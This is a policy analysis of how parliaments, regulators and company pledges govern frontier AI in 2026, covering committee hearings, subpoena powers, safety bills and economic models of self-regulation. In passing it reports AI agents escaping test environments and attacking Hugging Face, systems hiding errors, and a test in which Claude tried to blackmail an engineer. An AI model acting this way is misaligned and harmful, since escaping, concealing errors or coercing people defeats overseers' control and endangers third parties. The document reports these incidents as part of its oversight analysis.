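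OpenAI's quick announcement in July is weak evidence that a reporting law is unnecessary. Hugging Face had already gone public and told law enforcement, so OpenAI would have risked a great deal by staying silent. Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence, because the company searched its own records for incidents. But it did so after OpenAI's announcement had led people to ask whether other developers had the same problem.

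A formal case by the European Commission could settle whether the AI Act covers models before release. If the Commission won, developers would have to treat a model's escape from a test as a regulatory matter. The case might instead end in a binding promise from OpenAI, without a ruling. That could make OpenAI's tests safer within months, but other developers would remain unsure whether the Act covers their tests.

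California's lawsuit will test whether a court will hold a developer to its public assurances about safety. A ruling that does so would matter even in states with no AI law. The case could also show whether the state can get OpenAI's internal records. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If a judge orders it to hand over its full records, officials could learn when its staff first understood that the agents were escaping.

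The most useful case under SB 53 would be one against a developer that broke a promise in its framework without hurting anyone. The court would have to decide how precise a promise must be before the state can enforce it. If the state won, other developers would have more reason to follow their frameworks, or to make them vaguer.

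## What legislators learn by questioning company leaders

A lawsuit like California's can take years, but legislators can question a company within weeks of an incident. In autumn 2026, US senators wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, New York City's council questioned four developers, and a committee of British MPs questioned the same four eight days later. The companies revealed little they had not already made public. Some of the most useful answers came from former employees and government officials.

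### What a committee can compel

Most witnesses from AI companies appear because a committee invites them and refusing would look bad. An invitation has no legal force, but if it fails, the committee can issue a summons (a subpoena in Washington), which orders a person to attend or hand over documents. Newspapers often confuse the two. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reported a summons, although *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes letters of invitation.

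| | US Congress | UK House of Commons | Canadian House of Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a committee order people to attend and produce documents? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happens if they refuse? | Prosecution for contempt, with up to a year in prison | The House can declare them in contempt and reprimand them | The House can declare them in contempt and reprimand them |
| What happens if they lie? | Up to five years in prison, whether or not they took an oath | Prosecution for perjury if they took an oath, otherwise contempt | Prosecution for perjury if they took an oath, otherwise contempt |
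| Can it reach witnesses abroad? | Hardly, if they are foreigners | No | No |

Congress has the strongest powers of the three. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena. But the full chamber normally has to vote to refer such a case to the Justice Department, which then decides whether to prosecute, so a company on good terms with the administration has less to fear.

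British committees rely mostly on embarrassment to make witnesses cooperate. A standing order of the House of Commons lets the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee send for "persons, papers and records", but the Commons has not fined anyone for contempt since 1666. The political strategist Dominic Cummings refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The House admonished him the following year but took no other action, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

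Distance makes it harder for British and Canadian legislators to question company leaders, because the people who run most frontier developers live in California. Mark Zuckerberg turned down a British committee's invitations in 2018. In 2019 a Canadian committee summoned him and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, but neither came. The committee could only leave the summons open in case they visited Canada.

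Legislators can sometimes get a company's documents more easily than they can get its leaders to appear. In November 2018 the British committee learned that the founder of a small software company was visiting London with internal Facebook papers, which he had obtained through a lawsuit in California. It ordered him to hand them over and published many of them, although a Californian court had sealed them. This worked because the papers were in Britain, and an AI developer can easily keep its papers out of the country.

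### The Commons session of 13 October 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard three panels, each scheduled for an hour, according to its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Critics and researchers went first, then the companies, then officials. This order let MPs put the critics' evidence to the companies soon after hearing it.

#### Former staff

The best-known witnesses on the first panel were Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both left OpenAI. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that Kokotajlo called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". He also said he had felt pressure to soften his public writing, and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

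The claim about unpublished research is the most useful of these because MPs could ask OpenAI which studies it had held back and why. Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and acknowledged that its culture may have changed since then. Kokotajlo had left earlier that year, so neither could tell MPs much from direct experience about OpenAI in 2026, when its agents escaped.

Evidence from someone who had left a company more recently might have helped. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that MPs had invited Coxon to give evidence, but he was not among the witnesses on 13 October.

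Parliamentary privilege protects what witnesses tell a committee, so a company could not successfully sue former employees in a British court for breaking a confidentiality agreement in their evidence. That rule would not bind a Californian court.

#### The companies

Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith to the committee and OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon. Each heads his company's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, a senior director, and Meta sent Rob Sherman, its vice-president for global policy. None of the four was a chief executive or ran a safety team. If Booth-Smith had refused to attend, the committee could not have summoned him, because he sits in the House of Lords and Commons committees cannot summon its members.

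Before the session, the committee published some questions it might ask. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether safety testing before release should be "legally mandatory". Another was whether they accepted compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, models that copy themselves without permission, and signs that human control is failing. This list goes well beyond California's SB 53, which treats deception as a reportable incident only in narrow circumstances.

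In its most quoted answer, OpenAI told MPs "I cannot assure the committee" about rogue AI, and it warned that more incidents might come to light (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). Sam Altman had already said a week earlier that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

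The companies did not agree on legal duties. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). He did not say which company took which side.

The disagreement is unsurprising given the companies' records outside the hearing. OpenAI had already called for mandatory evaluations, while Meta had refused even to sign the European code of practice. Byrne's word "disarray" is a little harsh, since companies with different interests can be expected to want different laws, and MPs would have had more reason to worry if all four had made the same proposal.

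The format made evasion easy. Four witnesses shared one hour, including the questions. If the committee's 11 members had divided the hour equally, each would have had less than six minutes to question all four companies. A two-minute answer about the importance of safety could use up more than a third of that time.

#### The officials

The third panel included Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and two senior civil servants. According to Byrne, officials admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

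MPs had been asking about AI developers' obligations by letter for weeks. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In that letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. She also asked about Matt Clifford, who had taken a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research.

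McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied on Onwurah's deadline. He explained in detail when officials had learned of the conflict of interest, which decisions Clifford had to stay out of, and when Clifford would leave ARIA. On AI safety, he wrote only that Narayan would reply separately. Five days later, Narayan (2026) told Byrne, in answer to a different letter, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That statement commits the government to nothing, and the officials' plainer admission in October was more informative.

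Four weeks after the hearing, the committee ordered the printing of its report, which recommended filling ten gaps in British law.

### The report Anthropic would not hand over

A dispute over a document tested the committee's powers more directly than the hearing did. On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the published version, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

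Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), who runs the company's business in Britain and Ireland, said in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

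Byrne replied the same day. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish a document, but that a company can still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument on that point. If the redacted passages would help rivals, Anthropic has a good reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from 11 MPs. The company could still worry about leaks, but it might reduce that risk by having MPs read the report on its premises without taking notes, as Illinois will let developers require of their auditors.

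If Anthropic refuses again, the committee could order White to produce the report, since White works for the company in Britain. But this would achieve little if only staff in San Francisco have a copy, and the House of Commons would have to decide whether to punish White for withholding a document White did not have. MPs would also need technical help to judge the evidence. They could at least check whether Anthropic had redacted more than its stated reason required, which METR's readers cannot do.

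### Altman in the Senate

Altman's testimony to two Senate committees shows how much a company's position on legislation can change between hearings. In May 2023 he told a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. He also supported independent audits, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senators from both parties welcomed his proposals, since executives rarely ask Congress to regulate them.

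In May 2025 Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, asked Sam Altman about a European-style system in which companies need government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". (The EU does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale.) He still supported some regulation, as long as it did not slow American companies down.

The licensing agency Altman supported in 2023 and the prior approval he opposed in 2025 are similar enough that he had changed his position. He was free to do so, and the political climate had also changed under a new president who opposed heavy regulation. But a senator who had drafted a licensing bill based on his 2023 testimony would have lost an important supporter. OpenAI moved partway back toward its earlier position in June 2026, when it called for mandatory evaluations.

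At the 2023 hearing, Altman also made one checkable claim, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He had said much the same at a public event the month before, but the penalty for lying to Congress gave senators more reason to believe his testimony.

Jack Clark of Anthropic faced some well-informed questions in June 2025 at a House hearing mainly about competition with China. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, relays an account in which Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test where Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark suggested that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Dunn could ask the question only because Anthropic had published the result, and a company that published less would have faced easier questioning.

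### The senators' letters about Hugging Face

On 10 September 2026 two senators sent OpenAI separate demands about the attack on Hugging Face. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation into the attack and other cases of "AI models going rogue". Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted Sam Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess OpenAI's models.

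OpenAI responded publicly through a spokesperson, who said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The response added nothing to what senators could already read and did not address Van Hollen's request for access. That was the more useful of the two requests, because access would have let agency staff test OpenAI's account instead of just receiving it again.

Six days after the senators' letters, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems hid errors in some of them. OpenAI seems to have planned the disclosure regardless of the letters, because it had promised a framework for reporting such cases when it confirmed its part in the German wiki incident.

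A letter from a senator is only a request. Companies have more reason to answer Hawley's letter because it is part of a committee investigation, which can lead to a subpoena. Van Hollen's party was in the minority, so he would have needed Republican support to get one.

### New York City and Ottawa

Executives from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google appeared before the New York City Council on 5 October. According to KPRC AM 950's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), an OpenAI executive said she could not put a number on the risk of a catastrophic failure when asked, and the council's speaker called the answer "flippant".

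That seems unfair, since any figure would have been a guess. The council could have asked how large a risk OpenAI was *willing to accept*. A company can set that limit even if it can't measure the danger, and it would struggle to defend not having set one.

The companies also would not guarantee that their systems would always obey safeguards, which was honest. They would not promise to accept legal responsibility for harm either, so legislators now know that victims will probably have to sue for compensation, as the families from Tumbler Ridge are doing. The council introduced ten AI bills in connection with the hearing, though state law overrides city law where the two conflict.

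In Canada, the most productive questioning of OpenAI took place at the February meeting with ministers that led to its written pledges, not in a parliamentary committee. Nobody took an oath, and MPs could not cross-examine anyone. A committee could have summoned OpenAI's staff in Canada and put their answers on the public record, but it could not have threatened the company with a government bill.

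### Facts, promises and positions

| Occasion | What came out of it | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman in the Senate, May 2023 | Support for a licensing agency; OpenAI was not training GPT-5 | A position on legislation, and a fact he had largely given before |
| Altman in the Senate, May 2025 | Opposition to prior approval | A position on legislation |
| Senators' letters to OpenAI, September 2026 | A statement that pointed to a published report | Nothing new |
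| New York City Council, October 2026 | No figure for risk, and no guarantee on safeguards or liability | Nothing new, apart from the position on liability |
| Commons session, former staff | Allegations that OpenAI had blocked some research from publication | Allegations that MPs could follow up |
| Commons session, companies | A warning of more incidents; disagreement over rules | A fact Altman had given a week earlier, and positions on legislation |
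| Commons session, officials | The government had not decided how or when to act | A new fact, about the government |
| Byrne's letters to Anthropic, November and December 2026 | A refusal, with reasons | Nothing new about the research |

None of these results is a firm promise. Companies made their most specific pledges to the White House, the hosts of international summits and Canadian ministers, all of whom could offer them something or credibly threaten them. A parliamentary committee can usually only criticise and recommend. Its witnesses also tend to be policy staff, who may lack the authority to commit the company to anything new.

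### Whether an assurance binds anyone

Suppose a company's head of policy tells a committee in October, "We will give the government every new model a month before release," and in March the company releases a model without doing so.

In Washington, prosecutors would have to prove that the witness knew in October that the statement was false. If the company meant it and later changed its mind, nobody committed a crime. In Westminster and Ottawa, the committee could call the witness back and publish a critical report. None of the three legislatures could make the company hand over the model based on the promise alone.

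A witness who knowingly makes a false claim about the past, such as "We gave the government every model we released this year," could go to prison for it in Washington and would be in contempt of Parliament in London. Committees therefore have more to gain from asking about facts than from asking for reassurance. "How many times have your agents left a test environment since January?" is a better question than "Can you assure us that this will not happen again?" OpenAI could honestly answer "no" to the second question, but the first would have forced it to give a number, say that it did not know, or refuse in public.

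Litigants may also be able to use testimony against a company in court, depending on the country. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids courts to question what people say in parliamentary proceedings. A British customer therefore could not build a case on the claim that a company had lied to MPs, though the customer could sue over the same statement on the company's website. Canadian law has a similar rule. American law protects witnesses less broadly, and state attorneys general suing Meta over harm to children have quoted its executives' testimony to Congress. But companies can object that the American constitution protects attempts to influence legislation, which makes an assurance in a hearing less useful in court than one in an advertisement.

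A committee can still press companies to keep their promises. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to keep its inquiry open, track the commitments that companies make, and return to questions they did not answer. This would be much better than a single afternoon of questioning, provided that later members continue the work. It would help if the committee asked for each commitment in writing with a date, because statements like "we take safety very seriously" are too vague to track.

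### A regulator's right to information

A regulator with a standing right to information can question a company without waiting for a scandal or keeping to a six-minute slot, as legislators often must. A developer could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for misleading the European Commission, but would probably receive a reprimand for misleading UK MPs.

Investigators can also keep asking for something until they get it. OpenAI told MPs only that more incidents might come to light, whereas California's investigation led to the company's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control. The state's attorney general was unhappy with OpenAI's answers too, but he can ask a judge to order better ones.

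Britain's AI Security Institute has no right to demand access to a model. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A month later the committee could ask Anthropic about that decision and ask the institute's director what it meant for British security, but it could not get the model tested. With a power like the Commission's, officials could have demanded access without waiting for a hearing.

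One weakness of regulators is that they can keep what they learn to themselves. The Commission has not published OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its October requests. Semafor reports that organisations on the left and right in the United States have asked the Trump administration to release an AI security framework that it has refused to make public. The public learns something from an hour of committee questions, though in less detail than an inspector would see.

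Collecting records and holding public hearings therefore work best together. A regulator can collect the records, and a committee can then ask the regulator in public how many incidents companies reported, how many it investigated and whether it has ever had to refuse a release. Those questions are easier to answer than a request to quantify the risk of catastrophe, and the person answering would not be defending a product.

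## Whether pledges delay legislation or prepare it

A regulator can collect records only if a legislature gives it the power, and companies' promises may influence whether the legislature does. One hypothesis is that companies promise just enough to make a law seem unnecessary. Another is that legislators learn from the promises what is feasible and then make it compulsory.

### How a promise can forestall a law

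Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of the first hypothesis, with polluting companies in mind. It starts from the fact that getting a law passed is costly. People have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, and they will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the effort. In simplified form, the model has three steps:

1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves.
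2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law.
3. If the public campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. If not, the voluntary restraint is all there is.

Companies think ahead to the second step. They restrain themselves just enough that a law would no longer be worth the campaign.

Here is an example with invented figures. A law on safety testing would be worth $100 million to the public and cost developers $60 million, and the campaign for it would cost the public $30 million. If developers do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up $70 million better off. But suppose developers volunteer tests that are worth $75 million to the public and cost $40 million. A law would now add much less:

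$100 million − $75 million = $25 million

That is less than the cost of the campaign, so there is no campaign and no law. The developers save $20 million, and the public is $5 million better off than it would have been with the law. In this model, forestalling a law can be good for everyone.

The favorable result depends on companies keeping their promises. If the public believes the tests are worth $75 million and they turn out to be worth $40 million, the public has given up a gain of $70 million for one of $40 million. Polluters in the model restrain themselves before the public chooses, whereas AI developers mostly promise future conduct and have often rewritten such promises.

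The model also implies that companies can promise less where laws are harder to pass. If the campaign cost $80 million, perhaps because a president had threatened a veto, tests worth $25 million would be enough to prevent it. If the campaign cost more than $100 million, companies would not need to promise anything.

Maxwell and his co-authors tested part of this on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. This is evidence that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it does not establish that their restraint prevented one. A later paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, uses a model to show that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

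### Experiments on support for laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the idea more directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In an earlier version, Malhotra and colleagues (2017) found the effect only when nearly all companies took part. Most of the leading American developers have joined the White House's Joint Commitment, but Microsoft and Amazon have not, so it is unclear how strong its effect would be.

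*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports contrary evidence. In two studies, announcements that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics. Such an announcement may alert people to a problem they had not thought needed a law.

The two results may be compatible, because Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary programme, while the other studies covered laws requiring what companies had already announced. A pledge could therefore help a law that copies it but hinder one that goes further.

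Neither set of experiments was about AI safety, but surveys on AI suggest that most people do not want to leave its governance to companies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between different packages of rules. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, though Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

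*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in AI companies no longer had a significant effect on support for strong regulation once the analysis included how risky people thought AI was. This suggests that trust matters mainly because it makes AI seem less dangerous. If so, the pledges of 2026 may not have reduced demand for laws much, because the executives who made them were also warning that their products could endanger humanity.

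### The AI Safety Board bill

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the Joint Commitment, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. This procedure fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz did (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to prepare safety plans and report incidents within 30 days (twice California's deadline), or within 72 hours if there was an imminent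 threat to national security.

Warner had introduced a narrower bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a month after President Trump set up a voluntary scheme. The bill would make access for government testers compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* compares the two and notes that even the bill would not require government approval before release or force developers to fix what the testers find.

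| | Trump's executive order (June) | Warner's first bill (July) | Warner's second bill (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Federal agencies | The National Security Agency | The AI Safety Board |
| How long before release? | Up to 30 days | At least 21 days | At least 45 days |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What else must developers do? | Nothing | Register each frontier model | Meet the board's standards, have a safety plan and report incidents |

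The July bill set a fine of at least $100,000 for each day a model was on the market in breach of the access rule, after a week's warning. A developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe at least $36.5 million.

#### Why Cruz objected

Cruz said on the Senate floor that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He described AI as a race with China and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Roll Call's account of his reasons does not include the Joint Commitment.

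The timing also makes it harder to blame the Joint Commitment for the stalled Senate talks. That morning, before the executives met Trump, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that he and the Democrats did not yet agree on a bill of their own. He and Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic counterpart in the talks, said there would be no committee action before the November election. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had called consensus "elusive". Senators may have known that a White House deal was coming, but nobody has shown that this affected the talks.

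Congress had also failed to pass earlier proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Before that, a bipartisan group had proposed a safety review office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office. Congress was already failing to pass such bills, so its inaction hardly needs a new explanation.

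A single objection to a unanimous consent request does not show how most senators would have voted. Senators often make these requests knowing that someone will object, because the objection puts an opponent on the record.

The best evidence that the Joint Commitment took the place of a law comes from the House. Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House meeting without committing to any legislation. Roll Call reports that he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its "layers of internal and external review" instead of describing the law he would like. But *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that he was already speaking of a "partnership" with AI companies in mid-September. The Joint Commitment probably gave him a better argument for a position he had held for some time.

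Other senators drew different conclusions. Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted to know what "self-imposed regs" the companies could operate under, perhaps with some kind of certification, to get the process started. That is close to the second hypothesis. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

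### Britain's AI bill and the Manchester Compact

The British government has promised a law on the most powerful models since 2024 and has not introduced one. Its position has changed in stages:

- *June 2024.* Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech repeated the promise in softer words the following month.
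- *November 2024.* Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would come within a year and would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.
- *February 2025.* The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration.
- *September and October 2026.* The AI minister and officials told MPs that the government was still undecided.
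- *30 November 2026.* Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

The Prime Minister's Office said in "We need to draw a line in the sand" that Britain would seek the Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants international principles to come before any British AI bill.

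Kyle's plan is the clearest example of a government intending to turn a pledge into law. Companies had agreed to testing and it was already under way, so Parliament only had to make it compulsory. But the reported reason for the delay was American politics, and there is no good evidence that the pledges persuaded ministers to wait. The Dumfries House Principles cannot explain Burnham's choice either, because companies agreed to them a few days after he announced it. Existing voluntary testing may still have made a bill seem less urgent, since ministers could point to a working institute.

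The Compact differs from developers' pledges because governments would make it. It could help to prepare a law, since Britain would probably need one to oblige developers to disclose incidents or accept independent checks. It could also delay that law for years if Britain waits for every G20 member to agree. The members include China and the United States, whose president, Bloomberg reported in November, opposes "any form of robust regulation". The Commons business committee also wanted an international convention, but alongside domestic legislation.

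### The safety framework's path into law

The published safety framework is the best example of a voluntary practice that became a statutory duty.

| Date | What happened | Did it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks | No |
| May 2024 | Companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025 | No |
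| July 2025 | The European code of practice required a framework from companies that signed its safety chapter | Partly, because the code supports duties in the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California enacted SB 53 | Yes, from January 2026 |
| March and July 2026 | New York and Illinois enacted similar laws | Yes, from 2027 and 2028 |
| June 2026 | Two members of Congress circulated the draft Great American AI Act | Not unless Congress passes it |

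SB 53's findings refer to the developers' voluntary frameworks, which is documentary evidence that the frameworks influenced the law as well as preceding it. The federal draft in turn borrows from the states. It defines a "frontier AI framework", according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules on frameworks closely follow the state laws, including the requirements to review frameworks yearly and publish any material change within 30 days.

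The Seoul pledge's own contribution is less certain. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and the bill already required a written safety protocol. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit in 2023. Companies and governments were borrowing ideas from each other throughout, and California might have passed SB 53 even without the Seoul pledge.

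Legislators also copied only part of the pledge. SB 53 requires the safety framework but omits the Seoul promise to hold back a model with intolerable risks. SB 1047 included a ban on unreasonably risky releases, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. This is consistent with the idea that pledges make it easier to pass laws that copy them and harder to pass laws that demand more, but it does not prove it, because Newsom's stated objections were not based on the companies' promises.

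Canada is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim that pledges delay legislation. OpenAI's pledges after the Tumbler Ridge shooting did not stop the government from introducing Bill C-34 less than four months later. However, the bill is weakest on police referrals, where OpenAI had promised the most.

### What companies asked for in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies asked for laws, though they disagreed about which ones. They would have had little reason to ask if they had made pledges only to prevent legislation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes an industry urgently warning about its own technology while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act.

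In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. But he urged members to reject any requirement for federal approval before a release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. This is consistent with OpenAI's call for mandatory evaluations the same week, because a company can be required to take a test without the government having the power to act on the result.

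By September OpenAI was also the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate. Gold and Wu report that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, fearing that the talks would let the industry police itself. The proposal reportedly included a power to block unsafe models, so their fear makes more sense if developers' own practice would largely decide what counted as "reasonable" safety. The government would then seldom have grounds to use the power.

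Anthropic has put more weight on disclosure and on keeping state laws until something replaces them. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. Microsoft went further in December 2026, asking for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models.

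#### How critics explain the requests

Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asks what the companies have to gain. One possible gain is relief from state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes how, under the Great American AI Act, developers would accept federal duties in exchange for a three-year limit on some of the states' power to regulate. A weak federal law could therefore do more than any pledge to prevent strict rules, because a pledge cannot override a state statute.

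Companies may also want legislation because it would protect them from sudden decisions by officials. ARI points out that in June the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily and restricted Anthropic's models. ARI calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A company that already faces something like licensing may well prefer rules it can read in advance, even fairly strict ones.

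ARI also notes that the three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, but objects that no proposal so far would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It wants the government to have the final say on standards, and would let federal law override state law only narrowly, and only if the federal law was strong. These conditions are a fair test of the companies' sincerity, because a developer that mainly fears careless rivals should be able to accept both, while one that mainly wants to escape state laws would resist the limits on overriding them.

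### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

Pledges and bills often appear close together because the same incidents prompt both. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Rep. Lieu's office announced a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, OpenAI promised regular incident reports. The timing of the pledge and the bill doesn't show whether one caused or prevented the other.

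If Maxwell and his co-authors are right, promises should become stronger when the threat of a law grows and weaker when it fades. Researchers could check this over a longer period. Some of the record fits. Google and OpenAI made their safety frameworks more conditional in early 2025, just after an administration hostile to regulation took office, and companies promised more in autumn 2026, when senators were drafting bills. But the autumn promises also followed a summer in which AI agents escaped, and California was moving towards SB 53 while companies were loosening their promises.

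Lobbying records would be more revealing. If a company's lobbyists told senators in September that the Joint Commitment made Warner's bill unnecessary, that would be direct evidence of an attempt to forestall a law. To show that the attempt worked, researchers would need to find legislators who supported a bill before the pledge and cited the pledge when they dropped the bill. Johnson does not qualify because he had not supported a bill.

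An experiment could measure how pledges affect voters fairly cheaply. Researchers might ask 1,000 people whether the government should have the power to block unsafe models, and ask another 1,000 the same question after they had read the Joint Commitment. If support was 60% in the first group and 52% in the second, the pledge would have reduced it by eight points, about twice the margin of error. Researchers should also ask both groups whether outside audits ought to be compulsory, since the Joint Commitment already promises such audits. If reading it raised support for compulsory audits and lowered support for a power to block releases, pledges would be preparing the first kind of law and delaying the second.

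Congress will provide a less clear test. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so Warner would have to introduce his again. After the White House meeting, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for Democratic control, and Democrats did well in the November midterms. If the new Congress makes the Joint Commitment's audits compulsory and requires nothing more, the companies will have supplied the text of the law and perhaps limited what it requires.
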